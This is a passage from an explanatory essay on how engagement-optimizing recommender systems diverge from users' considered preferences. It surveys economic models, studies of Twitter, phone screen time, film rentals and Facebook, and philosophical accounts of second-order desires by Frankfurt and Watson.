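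The model also assumes that the viewer correctly predicts what a visit is worth to her. She doesn't need to know *p*, *q* and *v* separately, but her overall estimate has to be right. Utility therefore never falls below zero in the model, because she always leaves before a platform can make her worse off on average than she would be without it. Suppose she is naive in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense. The feed's moreishness is 0.9, but every evening she expects it to be 0.5. She opens the app expecting a gain of 4, watches 14 items instead of 6, and ends up with −4. She doesn't quit, because she expects a gain each time. She would presumably learn something from experience eventually, but until then the model understates the harm.

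Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that items are independent draws from an unchanging pool. In a real feed, the best items may come first, the recommender may adapt during the session, and a series may end every episode on a cliffhanger. They reply that sessions are short compared with the number of items on offer, so the pool hardly changes while someone watches. This is a better answer to the concern that good items will run out than to the concern that the recommender adapts.

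Variation between evenings also matters. If *p* is 0.7 on half of the viewer's evenings and 0.9 on the others, its average is still 0.8. But she now watches 2.3 unwanted items on a good evening and 9 on a bad one, or about 5.7 on average instead of 4. That is more than the 5 she gains from the items she wants. If she can't tell in advance what kind of evening it will be, she should quit the feed, even though its average moreishness makes it look worthwhile.

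The basic model also assumes that the viewer's interest ends all at once. Kleinberg and colleagues analyze an alternative in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The viewer then plans to stop after a certain number of items. As the feed becomes more moreish, she plans to stop earlier, because each further item carries a greater risk that she won't be able to leave. Session length therefore rises, drops when she moves her stopping point one item earlier, and rises again, whereas in the basic model it rises smoothly until a single sharp drop. The main conflict between engagement and utility remains.

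The paper's model leaves out habit formation. A viewer's hundredth evening on the app is just like her first, whereas in economic models of addiction, past consumption changes what a person gets from the next dose and from going without. This is why the paper uses the term "moreishness" rather than "addiction". It cites research from 2022 that suggests habits may play a major part in overuse, and leaves it to others to add them to the model.

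Finally, the model covers how long people watch, but not which item they pick. Anwar and colleagues model that choice, and their results count against the obvious remedy of recommending whatever is most valuable on reflection. They give each option an *enrichment*, its value to the user, and a *temptation*, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, with weights of, for example, 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation. The options always include something outside the platform.

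| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Travel series | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Outside the platform: clips on another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Outside the platform: sleep | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |

A good recommendation depends on what she would otherwise do. When her alternative is the other app and the platform recommends only the documentary, she watches the clips on the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If the platform recommends the travel series, she watches that and gets 5. When her alternative is sleep, recommending the documentary lets her go to bed, which gives her 9, while the travel series keeps her up and gives her 5. If the alternative is the other app on seven evenings in ten and sleep on the other three, recommending the travel series gives her 5 on average and recommending the documentary gives her 3.4.

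Anwar and colleagues prove that comparing the options in this way, one round at a time, is the best strategy for a platform that knows everything about the user except her current alternative, which is more than any platform knows. They also say their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than a social media feed, where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same.

### Training the algorithm

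So far the viewer could only stay or leave, but many people also try to change what a platform shows them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using 750 participants and a music player they had built. In the first session, everyone listened as they normally would. Before the second, the researchers gave people different descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes. Those told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time.

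The participants might have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. To check, the researchers promised only half of them personal recommendations at the end. That half behaved differently on almost every measure, which suggests that people were trying to influence their future recommendations. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported doing similar things on the platforms they use. Some avoided songs they liked for fear of getting too many of them, while others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. The experiment shows that people try to steer an algorithm when they know how it works. On a real platform they have to guess how it works, and the experiment doesn't show whether their efforts succeed.

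Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what it would take for someone with conflicting preferences to succeed with an algorithm that simply maximises engagement. In this model, the user's deliberative self decides whether to start on a recommendation, and her impulsive self determines how long she continues. One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and are hard to turn off. The same singer would be just right on another day, when she wants to relax, and plenty of other listeners want the songs anyway. Shirali applies the same reasoning to a chatbot that charges by use. Long conversations are profitable whether the user is a student who learns from them or an engineer who only wants a quick answer.

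Suppose that once the listener starts on the singer, she plays ten songs, which are worth 4 to her in total. Once she starts on calm music, she plays only four songs, but they are worth 5 in total. If she accepts every recommendation, an algorithm that maximizes plays will always recommend the singer. If she always accepts calm music, it will get more plays on average only when she accepts the singer less than 40% of the time, because 40% of ten songs is four.

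She also has to show the algorithm that she differs from the listeners who want the singer. If there are enough of them, the algorithm will recommend the singer to everyone until it learns more. Those listeners always accept, so her refusal sets her apart, and the algorithm switches to calm music. But by refusing, she gives up a stretch worth 4 now to gain 1 on each later recommendation.

Whether that pays depends on how far ahead she looks. Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight she gives to the next recommendation compared with the current one, and let the one after that count γ², and so on. Always accepting the singer is worth 4/(1 − γ) to her. Refusing once and then getting calm music is worth 0 + 5γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if 5γ > 4, or γ > 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here has to be longer than 5 recommendations. In general, it has to be longer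 than

(value of the rewarding item) / (value of the rewarding item − value of the tempting item)

Shirali calls this minimum the *burden of alignment*. It grows as the two items get closer in value. If the singer were worth 4.5 to her, she would need a horizon of more than 10, and if the singer were worth nothing, she could refuse without losing anything. So when the burden is high, accepting the singer loses her only a little on each recommendation, but the losses add up. Across 100 recommendations, always accepting the singer gives her 400 in total, while refusing the first one gives her 495. Shirali says that if she doesn't look far enough ahead to refuse, she ends up aligned with the algorithm, rather than the algorithm with her.

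A slightly inconvenient button for showing disinterest makes this easier. Without it, she can only communicate by giving up music that she would partly enjoy. With it, she can press the button whenever the algorithm recommends the singer and still accept just under 40% of those recommendations. If pressing lowers her payoff by 0.6, she gets about 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 = 1 from the first recommendation instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 4. If pressing barely lowered her payoff, the horizon would fall to 3.4, while if it lowered her payoff by 1.6, the advantage would disappear. In this model, the button helps because she can tell the algorithm what she wants without giving up everything it offers her, and the inconvenience itself doesn't help. Shirali assumes, however, that nobody presses the button on the content they like best. In practice, people might press it by accident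 or on a whim if it were very easy to press, and the algorithm would learn less from it.

Shirali also simplifies by assuming that the listener knows what each kind of music is worth to her, that the algorithm has accurate information about how every type of listener behaves, and that nobody makes new music in response to what gets played. Perhaps the most generous assumption is that every stretch of listening begins with a fully deliberate decision. The viewer's evening didn't, because the first clip was already playing when she opened the app.

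Shirali's listener also discounts the future steadily, so she has no present bias. Suppose instead that she is present-biased, like the viewer at nine in the evening, and counts everything after the current recommendation at half its value, with no other discount. Without a button, she would refuse the singer only if she expected more than nine recommendations in the session, instead of more than five. In a session of seven, she might well have planned to refuse before she started work, but she would accept the singer's first song when it came up.

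## How far apart are what users do and what they say they want?

The models show how engagement and preference can differ, but not how often they do on real platforms. To measure that, researchers need to know what a person wanted and either what she did or what an algorithm predicted she would do.

### Two timelines on Twitter

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Each user installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had selected for them (the engagement timeline) and hid the page so they couldn't read it yet. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed (the chronological timeline, which Twitter also offered as an option). Twitter's algorithm selected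 tweets by predicting about ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Participants then read both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

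The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings of chronological tweets vary.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

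If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that the average tweet in the engagement timeline was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. The engagement timeline was also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. Its tweets made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08 SD. Milli and colleagues got similar results when they had GPT-4 rather than readers label the tweets.

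The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to preferences. Across all tweets, people liked the algorithm's selection slightly better. On the same bell curve, its average tweet would beat about 52% of chronological ones. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the engagement timeline, so the extra time came with very little extra approval. For political tweets, the algorithm's average choice would beat only about 43% of chronological ones. The audit therefore supports the complaint that people did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them, but not the broader complaint that critics of engagement often make about its whole selection.

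The first ten tweets may also be too few to reveal moreishness. Milli and colleagues cite another team's finding that people see an average of about 30 tweets per session. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, most users still want to continue at the start of a session and the unwanted items come later, so someone could approve of all ten tweets and still regret reading many more.

The audit can't show how much of the gap comes from impulse, because the researchers didn't observe how people came to engage with tweets. Suppose a man reads a hostile tweet about a vaccine, looks up the facts and writes a careful correction. The algorithm may learn to show him more tweets like it, which he doesn't want, even though his reply wasn't impulsive. He could equally have lingered on the tweet because it made him angry. Either response would widen the gap between engagement and stated preference.

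### A timeline built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline that followed people's stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement timeline, and they made readers happier.

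However, the fall in hostility was one-sided. A Democrat's simulated timeline had fewer tweets from Republicans and less hostility towards Democrats, but about as much hostility towards Republicans as before. Milli and colleagues also found no significant difference between this timeline and the engagement timeline in how readers felt about the two sides afterwards. They warn that ranking by stated preferences could show people more of what they already believe.

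Many tweets tied in the simulation because there were only three possible answers, so the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without giving people more content from their own side. But the analysis was exploratory and used only about twenty tweets per person, around half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. People might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if the pool contained more of them.

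The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Among participants, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in the survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Twitter became X in July 2023 and has changed its ranking since the audit, so these results come from an older system.

### Later experiments with feeds

More recent experiments have changed what people see for weeks at a time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes one in which researchers randomly assigned active users of X to its ranked feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had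 no comparable effect. Neither switch affected how people felt about their political opponents.

The asymmetry likely arose because people on the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. This matters for the Twitter audit because Milli and colleagues treat the chronological timeline as a product of people's deliberate choices about whom to follow, though they acknowledge that the algorithm influences those choices over time. If it does, their comparison misses part of what the algorithm has already changed.

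Researchers have also tested whether hostile content is necessary for engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 social media users recruited between July and October 2024. Four were designed to reduce polarization and the fifth to improve people's knowledge of the news. The rankings had statistically significant effects on three of ten main outcomes: polarization, which fell; positive experiences on the platform; and active time. According to the paper's subtitle, the rankings did this "without Sacrificing Engagement". *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people's dislike of their opponents rose or fell when researchers moved hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down the feed.

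These experiments test how a ranking affects people over several weeks, which the audit couldn't do. They provide less evidence about preferences, since a person can become less polarized without getting a feed she would choose, or the reverse.

### Limits that people set for themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song compared the time people spend on their phones with the time they plan to spend. In 2020 the researchers recruited Americans through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an Android app that recorded screen time. The 1,933 people in the final sample spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the apps the study focused on (Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers).

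The researchers first asked people how they felt about their phone use. About 42% said they used their phones the right amount, and almost nobody said too little. Those who said "too much" wanted to use their phones 34% less on average. Averaged over all participants, the desired cut was about 20%.

The researchers then randomly gave 60% of the participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so participants couldn't raise a limit on the spot. Most people who reached a limit either had to wait several minutes for extra time or couldn't get any. The tool is a *commitment device*, which lets people restrict their own later choices.

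Nobody paid participants to set time limits on their apps, but 89% set limits tight enough to affect their use, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks. Time on the six kinds of app fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. The limits would have saved more time if people had not often asked for extra. They also spent about half of the saved time on other apps on the same phone.

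On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. This is hard to explain if people always do what they planned, since they would then have no use for a restriction. It fits O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated person, who foresees that she won't follow her plan. Participants were also slightly naive. Those with neither the limits nor any payment to cut down underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

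### Separating habit from self-control

Present bias and habit can both keep people on an app, so Allcott and colleagues ran a second treatment to separate them. They offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made people want to use them less later, which is how economists define a habit.

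The payments also let the researchers put a price on temptation. Since $2.50 per hour reduced daily use by 56 minutes, a reduction of a full hour would take about $2.68, assuming that people respond in proportion to the price. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, so the temptation they removed was worth

$2.68 × 24.3/60 ≈ $1.09 per hour

An hour on these apps seems worth $1.09 more to people in the moment than it did when they planned their day.

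To work out the long-run effect, the researchers treat habit as a stock that use builds up and time wears down. Each three-week period, the new stock is 0.299 times the sum of the old stock and the use in the period just ended. If someone's use stays the same for long enough, her stock settles at 0.299/(1 − 0.299) ≈ 0.43 times her use. Each minute of stock adds about 1.15 minutes of use. A lasting reduction of one minute therefore leads to a further reduction of 0.43 × 1.15 ≈ 0.49 minutes through weaker habit, which leads to another of 0.49², and so on. Without temptation, daily use would eventually fall by

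24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes

This is 31% of the original 153 minutes. About half of it comes directly from the lack of self-control and the other half from the habit it builds. In the model, removing habit but leaving temptation would lower use by 75 minutes. Those 75 minutes aren't necessarily unwanted, because a habit can also form when people learn to use something that is good for them.

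Unlike the 16%, which was measured, the 31% depends on the model, and one of the model's predictions failed. It predicted that the effect of the limits would grow over the twelve weeks as weaker habits made it easier to cut down, but the effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to payments and to limits. But their main estimate cautiously assumes that the limits removed all temptation, when people could often get around them, and most of their alternative assumptions produce larger effects.

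Of all the studies here, this one comes closest to measuring how much use is impulsive. The share is about a sixth by direct measurement and nearly a third by extrapolation. But the study measures only one of the four contrasts behind the labels System 1 and System 2, the one between now and later. A participant who exceeded her plan might have opened Instagram without thinking, or she might have thought about it and decided to stay another ten minutes. The study also doesn't cover which posts people saw, only how long they used each app.

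People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief with the same title, estimates that lack of self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It also lists reasons for caution. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread across platforms. The surveys also walked people through setting limits that matched their ideal use. Before the experiment, only 5% of the sample had used any app to limit their phone time, so simply offering such a tool would probably have less effect.

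### Does using less make people feel better?

People who used the apps less felt a little better, but only in some respects. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 SD. The limits raised it by 0.04 SD, which could have been due to chance. People reported better concentration and less distraction, but no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

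Experiments in which people deactivate their accounts for a while have found effects of similar size. The policy brief cites one in which four weeks without Facebook raised well-being by 0.09 SD, and another in which five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised it by about 0.05 SD. Neither experiment isolates the effect of unwanted use, because people who deactivate an account also lose the use they wanted.

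The economists' estimates show why a service can be both overused and worth having. The economists estimate that lack of self-control costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about 22 cents a day, and all American social media users $20.3 billion a year. But they also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. Similarly, the viewer may regret the last half hour of clips without wishing that the app didn't exist.

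### Films for later and films for tonight

The participants in the phone experiment knew that researchers were interested in their screen time. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) instead studied people who were simply renting films. It used four months of records from 2006, covering 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals, from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. For a flat monthly fee, customers could have three films at home at a time and keep them as long as they liked. When they returned one, the company sent the next available film on their list.

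Under this arrangement, people ordered films days or weeks ahead and decided which one to watch on the night itself. If they are present-biased, films with mostly long-term benefits should appeal to them more when they order than when they sit down to watch.

To identify such films, Milkman and colleagues used ratings from 145 American volunteers. Each volunteer rated 60 films from 1 to 7 on how much they were "should" films, valuable in the long term, and again on how much they were "want" films, enjoyable in the short term. The researchers subtracted the "want" score from the "should" score. Documentaries tend to score high on this scale and action films low. The researchers had ratings for 500 of the films that Quickflix rented out, from about nine people per film.

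The same customer kept films longer when the films scored higher on the scale. Customers were also more likely to return two films in reverse order if the first one they rented was more of a "should" film than the second. This effect was small. Milkman and colleagues report a 1.3% increase in the probability of a reversal, from a baseline of 12%. If they mean percentage points, about 13 pairs in 100 came back in reverse order instead of 12.

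Customers may also keep "should" films longer for reasons other than present bias. Before watching a film about a massacre, someone could reasonably wait for a free evening, the right mood and a partner who also wants to see it. Milkman and colleagues reply that the extra time shrank as customers gained experience with the service, which they argue shouldn't have happened if waiting had been the best policy all along. But experienced customers might have become better at predicting when they would have a suitable evening. They might also have learned which serious films they enjoy, which would be a change in taste or knowledge rather than self-control.

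The study also infers what customers watched, and when, from their returns. A customer who sends back a documentary after a month may have watched it on the first night and forgotten to post it, or may never have watched it. The raters were different people from the customers, so a film the average rater considers a duty may be a pleasure for a customer who loves silent cinema.

The records show a small, systematic difference between what people choose in advance and what they choose for tonight, but not how much of it is due to impulse. They also show that the documentary on the viewer's watchlist fits a pattern that existed before autoplay or personalised feeds.

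### What an algorithm learns from hurried choices

Unlike these studies, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) varied how quickly people chose, to study prejudice. The researchers reasoned that if people favour their own group more when they choose quickly, an algorithm trained on quick choices should learn more favouritism than one trained on slow choices.

Their model multiplies the value of an item from another group by (1 − *b*), where *b* measures bias and is larger when people are in a hurry. Suppose a post is worth 1 to a user, which gives her a 73% chance of clicking on it if a member of her own group wrote it. If someone from another group wrote it, the chance falls to 69% when she takes her time (*b* = 0.2) and to 62% when she hurries (*b* = 0.5). The post is worth the same to her in each case, but the algorithm receives only her clicks as data.

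In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a set of 42. Every film came with a recommendation from a stranger whose name suggested a race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a name carried no information about the film. To vary time pressure, they gave some participants five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, and gave others fifteen minutes and told them this was plenty of time.

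People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, and people in a hurry were 3.1 points more likely. The second experiment, with 753 white men, didn't reproduce this pattern. The preference was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

The researchers then trained separate algorithms on the hurried and unhurried choices and had them rank films for the same people. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher. In the second experiment, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9.

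A ranking can magnify a small preference because it uses only the order of the predictions. If people choose otherwise identical films 18% of the time when their own group recommends them and 17% when another group does, an algorithm that detects the difference will always rank the first kind higher. Agan and colleagues also point out that averaging over many choices makes a faint preference easier to detect. This could explain why both algorithms in the second experiment favoured the user's own group. It doesn't obviously explain why the algorithm trained on hurried choices favoured that group more strongly, when the hurried people themselves did not.

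### From the laboratory to Facebook

Agan and colleagues then looked for the same effect on Facebook. They had 662 American users share their screens and rate friends' posts on a scale from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Posts that users wanted to see tended to rank higher. But among posts that users rated equally, Facebook ranked those from friends of the user's own race higher. Posts from friends of their own race that users least wanted to see ranked nearly as high as posts from friends of other races that they wanted to see more.

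The researchers detected no bias of this kind in People You May Know, the feature that suggests new friends. In a separate survey of 300 people, users said they thought more carefully about adding friends than about reacting to posts. The results for Hindus and Muslims in India were similar.

This fits the idea that hurried behaviour produces a more biased algorithm, but the two features differ in many other ways, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. The survey also asked people how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar they were with each suggested friend. The Facebook results therefore can't isolate the effect of haste. In the first laboratory experiment, which does isolate it, haste added 1.7 percentage points to people's preference for their own group. The second experiment provides no evidence that haste increased this preference.

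In the Facebook study, people's stated preferences were less biased towards their own race than the feed was. In the Twitter audit, however, the stated-preference timeline had a larger share of tweets from people's own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party partly on reflection, so it would be a mistake to treat every preference for one's own group as an impulse.

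### Functional misalignment

Kristina Lerman combines several of these findings into a general theory in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. *Functional misalignment* is her term for a mismatch between the behaviour algorithms learn to predict and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. An algorithm can have this problem even when it works exactly as its engineers intended.

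Lerman describes three mechanisms. First, algorithms tend towards System 1 responses, which she thinks are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and more alike from person to person. Second, what people see affects what they do, which becomes the next round of training data. Third, she argues that when millions of people are in such loops at once, anger at opponents or envy of other people's looks can spread far enough to worsen polarization and mental health.

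The paper proposes a framework and a research agenda, but has no new data to test whether the three mechanisms work together in this way. Lerman notes that researchers still debate whether social media harms mental health. The evidence for feedback is stronger than the evidence that feedback depends on System 1. In the MusicLab experiment, which she cites, people listened to songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that did well early by chance gained more listeners because they were near the top, and different songs became hits in otherwise identical groups. Popularity would have been a poor guide to quality even if listeners had chosen carefully among the songs they heard.

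Her first mechanism also predicts a broader effect than the Twitter audit found. If algorithms generally favoured reactions over considered preferences, people should have liked the engagement timeline less overall, but they liked it slightly more. The theory may apply mainly to politics, or to what people see after the first ten tweets.

### Other explanations for the gap

Some people deliberately seek out extreme content. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which many viewers reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. Researchers had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers there. Subscribing to a channel is at least some evidence that a person wants it. People probably want part of what they see on Twitter too, since the stated-preference timeline kept the hostility towards readers' opponents. But that can't explain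 why people rated the algorithm's political tweets below those from accounts they had chosen to follow.

Another possibility is that asking the question produces the regret. Nichola, the ethicist at Gamaface, worried that people imagine the alternative would have been better. In the Twitter audit, readers who had just thought about whether a tweet was hostile may have been more inclined to reject it. But they answered the same questions about tweets from both timelines, so a general tendency to disapprove would cancel out. The questions could explain the difference between timelines only if they put readers off hostile tweets in particular, which is possible. In the phone experiment, the surveys may have encouraged people to see their phone use as a problem, but a passing mood is unlikely to make someone keep a limit for weeks or pay for one. The film renters answered no questions, so the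 questions can't explain their reversals.

People may also stay on a platform because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, which describes experiments with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. The students wanted money to give up the platforms, so by the usual measure the platforms benefited them. The result reversed when the researchers accounted for the harm to a student of being off a platform that other students still use. They concluded that many active users would prefer the platform not to exist.

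Suppose a student would have to be paid $40 to leave an app for a month while her friends stay, but would pay $15 for all of them, herself included, to leave together. She opens the app every day and sincerely says she wishes it were gone. She may have thought carefully about both using the app and wishing it gone, even though they look like a conflict between impulse and reflection. Better self-control wouldn't help her, because staying is her best choice as long as the others stay.

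A collective trap could explain why some people say they use their phones too much. It could also mean that deactivation experiments underestimate what people would gain by leaving together, since each participant gave up a platform that most of her friends still used. But a collective trap doesn't explain why people set time limits for themselves. The student in the example has no reason to restrict only herself, because her friends would carry on without her and she would miss their posts. Yet 78% of the people who received the tool in Allcott and colleagues' experiment kept restricting themselves, with no promise that anyone they knew would do the same.

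## Do deliberative preferences show what is really good for a person?

People who keep a time limit on Instagram have a wish about their own wishes. They want to be less tempted by the app, or at least to stop giving in. Philosophers have had trouble establishing that this is what these people really want, or the separate claim that they would be better off if they got it.

### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such wishes in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another clip. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or to be free of, a first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting it to be her will. For example, a doctor who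 treats addicts might want to crave their drug to understand them better, without wanting to take it. If a person does want a particular desire to be her will, Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*.

Frankfurt's main examples are three addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. The willing addict is delighted with his, and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He may think hard about how to get the drug, but never about whether he wants the craving to move him.

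The viewer could be like any of them. She might swipe through the clips while wishing she could stop, or she might be glad she enjoys them so much. Or she might compare apps and charge her phone in advance without ever asking whether she wants to spend her evenings this way.

The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, so he gets something he wants whether or not he takes it. But because he wants his desire to abstain to be the one he acts on, he *identifies* with it and withdraws from the craving. Frankfurt thinks this is why the addict can sensibly say that the craving is not his own and that he takes the drug against his will.

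Identifying with a desire need not take much thought. Frankfurt writes that some people, when they want to be kind, are kind without any forethought or effort, and he allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously. So a second-order volition doesn't have to be a deliberative preference. Nor does long deliberation always produce one, since the wanton, who has no second-order volitions, may be an excellent planner.

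The essay is also about whether a person's will is free, which is a separate question from whether her life is going well. The willing addict has no inner conflict about taking the drug, but it may still kill him. Even if the viewer identifies completely with her desire to watch the documentary, it takes a further argument to show that watching it would be better for her.

### Is a higher-order desire only one more desire?

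Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, doubted that second-order desires could play the role Frankfurt gave them. Suppose the viewer wants another clip but also wants to stop wanting it, because she once read an article about attention spans. Why should the second desire represent her any better than the first? It is of a higher order, but it is still a desire, so it only adds one more desire to the conflict. She may not even care whether it wins, in which case she is a wanton about her second-order desires. A third-order desire would raise the same question.

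Frankfurt foresaw this regress in his original essay. He wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this reply was either lame or an admission that orders of desire are not the fundamental idea. If "decisive" only means that she refuses to go up another level, she stops at an arbitrary point. If the commitment is what makes the desire hers, she could just as well commit directly to watching the documentary, and the second-order desire is unnecessary.

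Watson's own theory starts from Plato's view that judging something to be good motivates people separately from appetite. To value something, in this sense, is to think it worthwhile, and people can desire what they don't value. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath without thinking that doing so would be good in any way. More often, a person values both of her options but more strongly desires the one she values less. Her values are roughly the aims and principles that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. She acts freely to the extent that her judgements about what is worth doing determine what she does.

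Watson's theory fits the viewer's decision at lunch better than Frankfurt's does, because she asked herself what was worth watching rather than inspecting her desires and choosing among them. Watson's theory also leaves plenty of room for appetite. He points out that people value some activities, such as sex and eating for pleasure, only because they have an appetite for them, and that they would regard losing the appetite as a loss. Such activities may be the most worthwhile part of someone's life. The viewer could value laughing at silly clips in the same way.

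According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Frankfurt II*, the two theories would be nearly the same if valuing something were a kind of second-order desire, as the philosopher David Lewis held. But then Watson's objection would apply to his own theory too.

Watson explains why people can't disown their values the way they disown a craving. A person can reject some of her values only on the basis of others, so she can never reject all of them at once. But this doesn't address how she acquired them. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World* might have perfectly effective second-order volitions, and he concedes in a footnote that his own theory faces the same difficulty. The difficulty would also arise for anyone who got her idea of a good life from years of looking at a feed.

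### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt later relied less on the hierarchy of desires. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe his comparison with a person who checks a sum repeatedly until she decides she has checked enough. She could still be wrong, but she hasn't stopped at random. A person can decide in the same way which desire she wants to act on.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) describes a wholehearted person as one who does what she wants to do, is moved by the desire she wants to be moved by, and has no higher-order desire that conflicts with it. She doesn't have to be enthusiastic about the desire; weary resignation is enough. Frankfurt thinks that people accept most of their desires this way without noticing, so an impulse is a person's own unless something in her rejects it.

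If the viewer rejects her urge to watch another clip, even a strong urge gives her no reason to watch. Frankfurt imagines having a sudden, inexplicable desire to kill the son he loves. He says this desire would give him no reason at all to do so, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh. But few people feel this way about another clip. They usually just think sleep is more important, so the clip still counts for something. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, clips are worth nothing to the viewer once she has had enough. That fits an urge she has rejected better than one she merely ranks below sleep.

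Frankfurt also separates wanting something from caring about it. A person may want to flick away a crumb and not mind if the desire disappears. Someone who cares about a thing wants to keep wanting it, and tries to revive the desire if it fades. If the viewer's interest in the documentary is gone by Thursday and she doesn't miss it, it was closer to wanting than to caring, even though she thought about it at lunch.

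Wholeheartedness also has critics. Michael Bratman pointed out that a person may stop questioning a desire because she is exhausted or depressed. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that Frankfurt's later theory fails because it still depends on the person's own attitudes to her desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, doubts that Frankfurt ever solved the regress. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* questions the ideal, arguing that people who prize a harmonious and consistent self lose a great deal by doing so. A mother with a sick child and a job that other people's lives depend on would hardly be better off if she felt no conflict.

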